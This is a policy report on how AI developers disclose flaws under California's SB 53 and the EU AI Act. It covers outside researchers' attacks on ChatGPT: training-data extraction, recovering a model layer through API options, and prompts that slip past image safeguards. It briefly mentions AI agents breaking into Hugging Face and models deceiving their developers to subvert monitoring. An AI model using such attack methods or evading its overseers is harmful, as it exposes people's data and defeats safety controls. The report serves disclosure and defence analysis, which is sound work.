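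The developer can give independent testers confidential access to information that really is dangerous. The UK institute, for example, used data from Mythos 5 that Anthropic does not offer the public, and published its conclusions through the system card. This works only if the testers have enough time and can report bad results.

Disclosure can also expose a poor safeguard. The first version of the card described hidden measures that would make Fable less effective at helping people build frontier AI models. These could have misled researchers who had done nothing wrong and distorted outside tests of the model. On 10 June, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) called attention to the passage. By the next day, Anthropic had changed the safeguard so that an Opus model takes over such requests, as it does for Fable's other classifiers.

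## California and EU rules on what developers must disclose

Anthropic chose which of Fable 5's weaknesses to describe, but by then the law required it to publish something. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most powerful models to publish certain information by the day of release. EU law has required safety testing and documentation since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Both laws mainly address very large harms, so they don't cover many of the weaknesses in the earlier cases. California relies more on publication than the EU, which collects more detail but keeps most of it private.

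### The voluntary period

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety tests and important limitations. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they applied those frameworks. Neither set of promises included a deadline for a model's report or a penalty for failing to produce one.

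Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but published no model card until 16 April. It said that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing and red-teaming, and that it had planned to publish a card once the model was generally available. Google had some reason to wait, since results for an early version can soon be out of date, but people who use a free app face the same risks whether or not the developer calls the model experimental. xAI took longer with Grok 4, publishing its card 42 days after release.

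California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

### What SB 53 requires developers to publish

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

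Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card, so the law now requires some of what developers used to disclose there voluntarily.

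The deadline would probably have applied to a release like Gemini 2.5 Pro's. SB 53 exempts models that a developer shares primarily for development or evaluation. A company might argue that an experimental release qualifies, but that would be hard to argue for an app open to the general public.

Large developers must also publish the framework itself, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and decides whether to release a model. SB 53 requires each company to follow its own framework but sets no thresholds or standard for the safeguards, so a cautious company with a strict framework has more to comply with than a careless one with a loose framework.

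The definition of catastrophic risk determines most of what the public will learn. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
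- evade the control of its developer or user.

Grok's sexualised images, most prompt injections and Fable 5's poor handling of conversations about self-harm would therefore fall outside the required risk summaries. The wording on cyberattacks covers only those a model carries out without human oversight, which would exclude an attack that a person directs using an exploit written by a jailbroken model. On that reading, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5, but OpenAI included it in its system card anyway.

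A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule is good because readers at least learn that something is missing. However, the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a company can leave out details by writing a short summary, without redacting anything.

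### Incidents and penalties in California

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four types of incident involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth type is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which counts even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

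It is doubtful whether this definition covers the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the break-in injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, it would not qualify on its own, so coverage may depend on whether the agents also deceived OpenAI. In September, Newsom asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like this one to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also wants a stronger law, one that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

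The public will see little of what developers report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the risk summaries from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report that combines and anonymises the incident information.

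A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they have duties under the law but do not face this fine.

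Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report serious dangers or violations. This helps because they are the most likely to know when a system card omits something important.

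The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53's approach of making companies produce evidence on which to base later laws. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be obsolete, but that waiting is also dangerous. It also concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. These judgements seem right, but the evidence will be of limited use until someone other than the developer can check it.

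On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom's experts recommended independent testing throughout training and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that they want developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and that they suggested having the state assign evaluators to companies. Assigning evaluators could matter more than shortening the deadline, because a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can hire a different one after a bad report. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

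### The EU's duties and its code of practice

The EU AI Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of risks includes weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This list is wider than California's and does not exclude cyberattacks directed by a person.

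The act requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data, but not a report of its safety tests. They must also give companies that build the model into their products information about its capabilities and limits. This information could matter a great deal to API customers, who may not get the safeguards in the developer's own app.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a detailed way to meet the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but Meta declined. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the act and demonstrate their compliance by other means.

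The main document under the code is the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the law firm BCLP, they submit it before the model goes on the market, and it covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks. The developer must also justify releasing the model by explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, whereas a California transparency report can simply summarise the results.

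The public gets much less, and a developer can make a case for publishing very little. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Incident reports are also private, but their deadlines are shorter than California's for some types of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody was injured.

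The EU code requires more outside evaluation than SB 53 does. California requires a large developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but does not require it to use any. Signatories to the EU code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find suitable evaluators after a proper search. The second exception is understandable because few people can do this work, but a company that starts looking late might benefit from it.

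After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

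This is a limited form of the safe harbour that researchers have proposed for the whole industry. It protects evaluators the company has accepted, but may not protect an outsider who discovers a jailbreak. But the deadline stops a company from suppressing an unwelcome result indefinitely by saying it is still working on a fix. In *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, the security company HackerOne says the final code reflects many of its recommendations on red-teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties. HackerOne sells these services, so it has an interest in their wider use.

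### What the Commission has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order corrective steps, and restrict or recall a model. From that date, it can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

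The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name its recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

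In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) described the Commission as reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. According to Mondaq's more detailed account, that number refers to the requests about copyright and training data, not the ones about safeguards. Neither set of requests is a finding that a company broke the law.

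The incidents involving AI agents led the Commission to take a sharper tone. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This testing could help enforcement more than the threat of a recall, because without it the AI Office has to judge a Model Report largely on evidence the developer selected.

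### A universal jailbreak one week before launch

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code finds a universal jailbreak a week before releasing a model. The jailbreak makes the model give detailed help with biological weapons, and nobody outside the company knows about it.

California does not require the developer to report a jailbreak found in testing to the state, because it has caused no harm and is not a critical safety incident. By release day, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the results. If its framework includes jailbreak tests in that assessment, the summary should reflect the finding, but a sentence saying that testers found jailbreaks and the company responded might be enough. The developer does not have to publish the jailbreak, how many hours it took to find or its success rate after the repair.

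A developer must not mislead readers of its system card. If the card falsely claimed that testers had found no universal jailbreak, the developer could face a penalty. It could also face one for releasing a model with such a flaw if its own framework ruled that out. But frameworks often use general terms that leave room for interpretation, as Anthropic's standard for the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 did.

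In the EU, the developer must take the jailbreak into account in its Model Report, because a technique that defeats the main safeguards directly affects whether the risk is acceptable. If the developer can't finish the report within a week, the code allows up to 15 more business days, provided the developer is acting in good faith and gives the AI Office an interim version. The developer does not have to describe the jailbreak in its public summary.

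| What happens | California | EU, for a signatory to the code |
|---|---|---|
| The developer repairs the flaw before launch | Publish a summary of the risk assessment and results; no private report | Cover the finding and the repair in the Model Report; publish a general summary if necessary |
| The developer launches without a repair | The same, but a misleading statement or a breach of its own framework can bring a penalty | Justify to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable; if it is not, do not launch |
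| Someone later uses the jailbreak in an attack that kills 60 people | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger | Report to the AI Office within 10 days |

A developer that has not signed the code must still assess and reduce the risk, but it does not have to send a Model Report in advance, so the AI Office might learn of the jailbreak only by asking. Neither regime requires the developer to warn other companies whose models may share the weakness.

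### Two indexes of disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, one of two regular scorecards that compare how much developers disclose. Companies can earn one point on each of 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how a company built a model, the model itself, and its use after release. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored 40 on average, down from 58 in the previous edition in May 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

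The fall is less dramatic than it looks, because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. The index also gives disclosing energy use the same weight as disclosing a dangerous capability, which is debatable. It rewards disclosure regardless of content, so a developer that reported that its safeguard worked badly would outscore one that didn't report a good safeguard.

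The non-profit Future of Life Institute tries to judge conduct as well in its AI Safety Index. For the Winter 2025 edition, it used public documents and a survey of the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Eight experts graded eight companies in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, were in the D range.

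These grades depend on the judgement of a small panel, and other experts might weigh the evidence differently. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so companies can question its choice of indicators. The experts also mostly see what companies choose to reveal, so a low grade may mean that a company does poor safety work or merely that it discloses little about it.

Both indexes are useful for identifying companies that disclose very little, and xAI does badly on each. They are much less useful for comparing companies near the top. IBM's score of 95 is impressive, but its models are not among the most capable, so it has fewer dangerous results to disclose than OpenAI or Anthropic.

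## Three flaws reported by outside researchers

The disclosure laws in California and the EU mostly concern what developers know about their own models. Outside researchers also find weaknesses and can report them through coordinated disclosure. OpenAI received such reports in three cases between 2023 and 2026. In one case, OpenAI and Google mostly fixed the flaw by changing their APIs. In the other two, OpenAI blocked the attacks that the researchers had reported, but related attacks still worked.

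### Training data from ChatGPT

A language model memorises some of the text it learns from, sometimes including people's contact details or copyrighted work. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT repeat such text word for word. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and several universities, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API.

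The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in API fees. The longest had over 4,000 characters. They found complete poems, paragraphs from novels, program code and a real person's email signature. They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained details that matched text from the web. That figure includes much besides private individuals' details, such as fax numbers and web addresses. The researchers say the outputs contained details about dozens of private individuals.

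A model can also invent a convincing phone number, so the researchers had to show that the text was real. They collected about nine terabytes of web text and counted an output as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive fragments matched it exactly. Chance matches of that length are very unlikely. The researchers also compared their collection with news articles written later and, apart from quotations, found no overlap longer than 25 fragments.

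The rule misses any training text that was absent from the researchers' collection. They searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, while the automatic method had found only 70, so the figure of 10,000 passages is probably too low. Nasr and colleagues thought someone with a bigger budget could extract about a gigabyte of training text. This rough estimate assumes that new passages would keep appearing at about the same rate as in GPT-Neo, a smaller open model they had queried far more often.

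ChatGPT had looked unusually safe on earlier tests. With an existing extraction technique, only 0.02% of its output belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.85% for a presumably similar OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting. The new prompt raised ChatGPT's rate about 150-fold. Its chat training had evidently hidden the memorised text without removing it. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginning of a passage they had already extracted from it, the model completed the next part only 3.5% of the time, so anyone relying on that standard check would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

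*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post for general readers, recommended testing the base model as well as the finished model and the complete product. The base model is the version that exists before chat and refusal training, so this goes further than the bare-model tests in OpenAI's later system cards, which only remove the filters. The researchers acknowledged that a bad result for a base model may not matter for the product. For example, any model trained on internet text can write hate speech, and later training is supposed to prevent that. Memorised personal data is different because a single successful extraction can expose someone, so it is worth knowing how much of it the model contains.

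### Patching an exploit without fixing the weakness

Milad Nasr, one of the researchers, noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper. On 31 July, the group found that the output matched known training text. It sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and discussed the attack with the company. It published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft, which is a standard waiting period in software security. The group also sent drafts to the developers of the open models it had studied.

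The delay gave OpenAI time to respond, but it could not keep the behaviour secret. In early August, before the group contacted OpenAI, several other people independently found the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. They did not realise that the output was training data, but someone could have made the connection at any time. That risk is a good reason to set a firm limit on the delay, even if the developer has not finished its repair by then.

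OpenAI blocked the original prompt. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused the prompt when reporters tried it. SecurityWeek also reported that the attack no longer worked, but that the researchers did not consider the underlying problem solved.

The researchers distinguished a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, which is an attack that uses it. For example, a badly written website may treat text typed into a form as a command to its database. A firewall that rejects one dangerous phrase will stop one attack, but the flaw will remain, so an attacker can look for another phrase. To fix the vulnerability, a programmer has to rewrite the part of the site that handles the text.

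ChatGPT's underlying weaknesses were that it had memorised training data and that unusual input could make it stop behaving like a chatbot. OpenAI could block the reported prompt with a filter or by training the model to refuse it. Neither measure would remove the memorised text from the weights, and a prompt that looked completely different might make the model output that text again.

Fixing the memorisation itself would probably mean training a new model differently, which could make it more expensive to run. Nasr and colleagues found that models memorise more when developers train them for longer than is efficient for their size. Developers often do this on purpose because a small model with extra training can match a larger one and costs less per use. No company could make such a change within 90 days, so the delay realistically served to give OpenAI time to block the known attack.

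The researchers had warned that other exploits might extract the same data, and later work supports that warning. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT. One may be the original attack, since the paper builds on the 2023 study, but the other suggests that blocking a single prompt was not enough.

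The patch was still worth making because anyone could have copied the published prompt. A developer would mislead its customers only if it called such a patch a complete fix.

### Part of a model, recovered through the API

Several of the same researchers then found a flaw that threatened OpenAI's trade secrets rather than other people's data. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes how they recovered exact information about the weights of OpenAI's models using ordinary API queries.

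In its last step, a language model turns its internal state, a list of h numbers, into a score for each of the l text fragments it can write next:

scores = W × internal state

W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. The number h is the model's width, which is often a good guide to its total size. OpenAI had kept such details secret. The researchers recovered h for five models. For two of them, they also recovered the whole of W, but multiplied by G, an unknown square table with h rows and columns. After they accounted for G, their weights were nearly identical to the real ones.

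W is a small part of a model. The smallest version of Meta's open LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 fragments and a width of 4,096, so its W contains about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model's 7 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

It was also cheap:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
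|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chat version | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The final column contains estimates because the researchers chose not to recover the last three layers, to protect the weights. OpenAI had approved the tests in advance and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. They published the other three because OpenAI had retired those models. They also deleted the data from the attack.

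OpenAI's cooperation made the research more reliable, since outsiders could not have checked their answers without it. The group's good connections may have helped. Most members worked at Google DeepMind or at universities, and one worked at OpenAI. Researchers with the same finding but no such connections might have waited much longer for permission.

Carlini and colleagues thought the theft of one layer had no immediate practical consequences. It mattered because nobody had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed language model before. Many researchers, including some of the group, had considered such attacks impractical against commercial products.

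### A repair to the interface

The researchers first had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023 they realised it would work on commercial APIs, and they built a working attack in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variation of the attack worked there. After 90 days, Google changed its API. OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers published later that month. This timeline comes from a web post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

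The attack depended on two API options. One showed customers the probability the model assigned to each of the most likely fragments, and the other let them make chosen fragments more or less likely. Both have legitimate uses; a company might use the second, for instance, to keep a model's answers in a fixed format. Google and OpenAI restricted using both options in the same query, which made the attack much more expensive but left each option available on its own.

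The other defences that Carlini and colleagues considered had larger drawbacks. Removing the second option would have taken a useful feature from everyone. Adding random noise to the scores could have made the model less useful. Limiting suspicious queries would have required the company to track what customers asked, and an attacker could have spread the queries across several accounts. Restricting the combination was a sensible compromise, though customers whose software used both options together would have had to change it.

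The attack is still possible under the restriction, but the researchers estimate that it costs about ten times as much as when both options are available. If the same ratio applied to the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cost of recovering its final layer would rise from about $8,000 to $80,000. A rival AI company could easily afford that, but it would be a high price for a small part of an old model.

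By the researchers' own distinction, the API change was not a complete fix either, because the scores still depend on W in the same way and removing that dependence would require a less efficient model design. But it was much more robust than blocking a prompt. The attacker needed particular numbers from OpenAI's servers, and the company could stop supplying them in that form, however the attacker worded a query. OpenAI cannot protect memorised text in the same way, because its product has to return text.

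Anthropic and some other developers were never vulnerable because they had not offered the second option. Their customers had fewer features, but the companies didn't need an emergency repair. Anthropic made a similar choice when it later stopped customers from writing the opening of Claude's answers.

APIs that show probabilities still reveal some technical details. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) found that 20 of these values from a single query show which number format a model uses for its scores. The results suggest that OpenAI switched from a 32-bit format in GPT-4 to a 16-bit one in GPT-4o. The number format is far less sensitive than a layer of weights, but OpenAI may not have intended to publish it.

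### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT images

Mindgard is a British company that sells security testing for AI systems. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, is also a professor of computing at Lancaster University. The company has relevant expertise, but alarming findings help it attract customers, so it matters which of its findings others have confirmed.

Mindgard discovered on 1 January 2026 that it could get sexualised images of real people from ChatGPT. It reported this to OpenAI on 28 January and published its findings on 19 February, 22 days later.

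OpenAI responded before publication, describing the cause as a bug and thanking the researchers. According to Mindgard's *Bypassing Image Safeguards in ChatGPT* (2026), the company said it had fixed the behaviour and that it "should no longer be possible to generate these types of images". That claim was too strong, because by June Mindgard had found another way to produce nude deepfakes, and it showed the BBC a new image as evidence.

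In May, Mindgard reported a second problem. A prompt that did not ask for violent or sexual content led ChatGPT to produce both. The images included a dead young woman covered in blood and a frightened woman tied up in a bare room. The people in the images were adults the AI had invented. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of the BBC's report dated 18 June, says Mindgard received only an automated response. The researchers believed OpenAI had tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block.

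After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated and added safeguards against "this type of prompt". The BBC also understood that OpenAI was still adding measures to discourage the model from making images in response to such prompts. Mindgard then made further small changes to the prompt and still obtained disturbing images. Mindgard published its own article on 22 June, and OpenAI had apparently still not answered the May report by then, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

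The BBC's reporters saw some of the images, so there is little doubt that ChatGPT could produce them, but they could not establish how often it did so. The published accounts give no success rate, whereas the training-data study measured how much of ChatGPT's output was memorised. A prompt that works every time is much more dangerous than one that works once in a hundred attempts, especially if ordinary users might try something similar. The BBC also called GPT-5.4 the latest public version of ChatGPT, but InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) described it as the second most recent. Anyone repeating the test would need to know which version to use.

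OpenAI's description of its repair suggests that it focused on checking the request. This attack is hard to stop there because the request did not mention the prohibited content. OpenAI also checks finished images, and that check should catch a picture of a mutilated body however the user asked for it, so the more serious failure was probably in the image check. Improving that check would protect against many different prompts at once, although the generator could still draw the same images. OpenAI may have made some of these improvements since. It built the safeguards for Images 2.5, released in September, on the same foundations as those for Images 2.0 and added others, but this alone does not show whether Mindgard's techniques would still work.

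The same prompt also worked on Grok. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had used it to produce nudity and gore, though the images were less realistic in style than ChatGPT's. Grok's developer, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request for comment. The company warns in its terms of service that Grok may produce sexual or violent content in response to suggestive language. That warning does not excuse these results, because the prompt never explicitly asked for such content.

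When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed and supplied a video of the attack working. Both accounts may be true. If a prompt worked on 10% of independent attempts, someone who tried it five times would see only refusals 59% of the time. A few failed attempts by a journalist are therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed a flaw, particularly for image generators, whose results vary from one attempt to the next.

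### How the developers responded

The table compares the three cases, with Mindgard's two reports listed separately:

| | Training data | Model weights | Images, first report | Images, second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 11 July 2023; understood on 31 July | Idea in 2020; practical in October 2023 | 1 January 2026 | By May 2026 |
| Reported | 30 August 2023 | December 2023 | 28 January 2026 | May 2026 |
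| Published | 28 November 2023 | March 2024 | 19 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Report to publication | 90 days | About 90 days | 22 days | About 3 to 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's reply | Discussed the attack | Gave permission and confirmed results | Said it had fixed a bug | Automated; a statement after the BBC's inquiry |
| Repair | Blocked the prompt | Restricted a combination of API options | Unspecified fix | Added safeguards against similar prompts |
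| Afterwards | Memorised text remained | Attack possible at about ten times the cost | Another approach worked | Small changes to the prompt worked |

OpenAI's repair was much better in the second case than in the first because the second attack depended on an interface that the company controlled. The length of the delay does not explain the difference, since OpenAI had 90 days in both cases. A longer delay before Mindgard's first publication might have let OpenAI find the other approach, but the company had already declared the problem fixed and may not have been looking.

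A fixed period is still useful because it gives both sides a date to plan for. Under the EU's code of practice, companies can normally delay an evaluator for 30 business days, about half the customary 90 days. The shorter limit seems reasonable for a harmful prompt, since a company can block one quickly. A change to an API may take longer if customers have to rewrite their software. In either case, researchers shouldn't have to wait until the developer has removed the underlying weakness, which may never happen for memorised data or image generation.

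OpenAI could have improved both image repairs by asking Mindgard to attack the product again before announcing that it was safe. People who find a flaw are usually good at finding variations on it, and Mindgard found some after both repairs. OpenAI had attempted a retest of this kind for GPT-5.5.

How a company replies also affects whether researchers cooperate next time. In the model-stealing case, OpenAI confirmed the results and explained which ones it wanted to keep private, and the researchers agreed. An automated response gives researchers no such reason to delay publication, because they cannot tell whether anyone has read the report, whether a fix is under way, or whether publishing would expose users to an attack the company is about to block.

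This problem extends beyond image generators and OpenAI. Mindgard says in *Ten of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning advice* that Snap responded quickly and clearly to another of Mindgard's reports in 2026, while Anthropic's process failed to address the substance. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it suggests that even a developer with a large bug bounty can handle a report badly.

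Press attention made the clearest difference to Mindgard's second report. OpenAI sent an automated reply in May but announced new safeguards after a call from the BBC. The safeguards cannot be credited entirely to the BBC, since OpenAI may already have been working on the problem, and Mindgard thought the company had tried to block the prompt earlier. The press had less influence in the other cases. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the public knew about the flaw, and Grok's developer ignored Axios.

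Journalists are also a poor substitute for a working reporting channel, because most flaws aren't newsworthy. The security company PromptArmor found that OpenAI's API log viewer could leak data from other companies' applications. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, the report was marked "Not applicable" even after four follow-ups. When PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and began working on a fix. OpenAI had never seen the original report, because Bugcrowd, an outside company that screens reports for OpenAI, had handled it.

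## The 2025 proposal for flaw reports and legal protection of researchers

Mindgard received an automated reply to its second report about ChatGPT, and PromptArmor's report never reached OpenAI. To prevent such failures, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposed that researchers use a standard report form, that developers legally protect people who test their systems in good faith, and that a new organisation pass each report to every company it affects. Researchers have since built a working version of the form, and a bounty platform has written a promise of legal protection. The large developers have changed less, and most still exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

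### What the paper proposed

Longpre and Appel, who helped to write the paper, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Independent researchers who test AI systems lack legal protection and have no established way to send a finding to everyone who needs it. Many therefore keep quiet or tell only one developer, even though a flaw in one system is often present in others.

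Under the group's proposed rules of conduct, researchers should avoid harming real users and systems, protect people's privacy, test only what the developer has opened to testing, and give the developer a chance to respond before they publish.

In return, developers would run a proper reporting programme. Many companies offer only an email address, which makes it hard to report a flaw anonymously or track its repair. The group recommends an interface that allows both, a published policy, and bounties for a wide range of flaws. Existing bounties often cover only security, so a researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous mental-health advice may have nowhere to report it. Developers would also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the rules.

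A Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass reports to the companies and agencies concerned, including businesses that build a flawed model into their own products. It would decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw secret and handle developers' requests for more time. At present, each developer negotiates the timing of disclosure with the researcher.

The authors came from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Two of the organisations, Bugcrowd and HackerOne, run bounty programmes as a business. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, say their company argued at the workshop that led to the paper that methods from software security could work for AI. The academic authors, who do not share HackerOne's commercial interest, reached the same conclusion.

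### The report form, filled in

Suppose a researcher finds that Quillby, an imaginary travel assistant, often gets museum opening days wrong when asked in Welsh, saying that museums closed on Mondays are open that day. The table shows how the researcher might complete the form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Quillby 3.2, free mobile app, used in the UK |
| Timestamps | Tests on 4 May, 09:10 to 11:40; report sent on 5 May |
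| Description | Quillby gives wrong Monday opening hours when the user writes in Welsh |
| How to reproduce it | Ask in Welsh, in a new conversation each time, whether each of the 200 museums on the attached list opens on Mondays |
| Policy violated | The developer's promise to take opening hours only from a museum's own website |
| How often it happens | 23 wrong answers out of 200 in Welsh, 2 out of 200 in English |
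| Tags | Accuracy; low severity; affects Welsh speakers; may affect other assistants |

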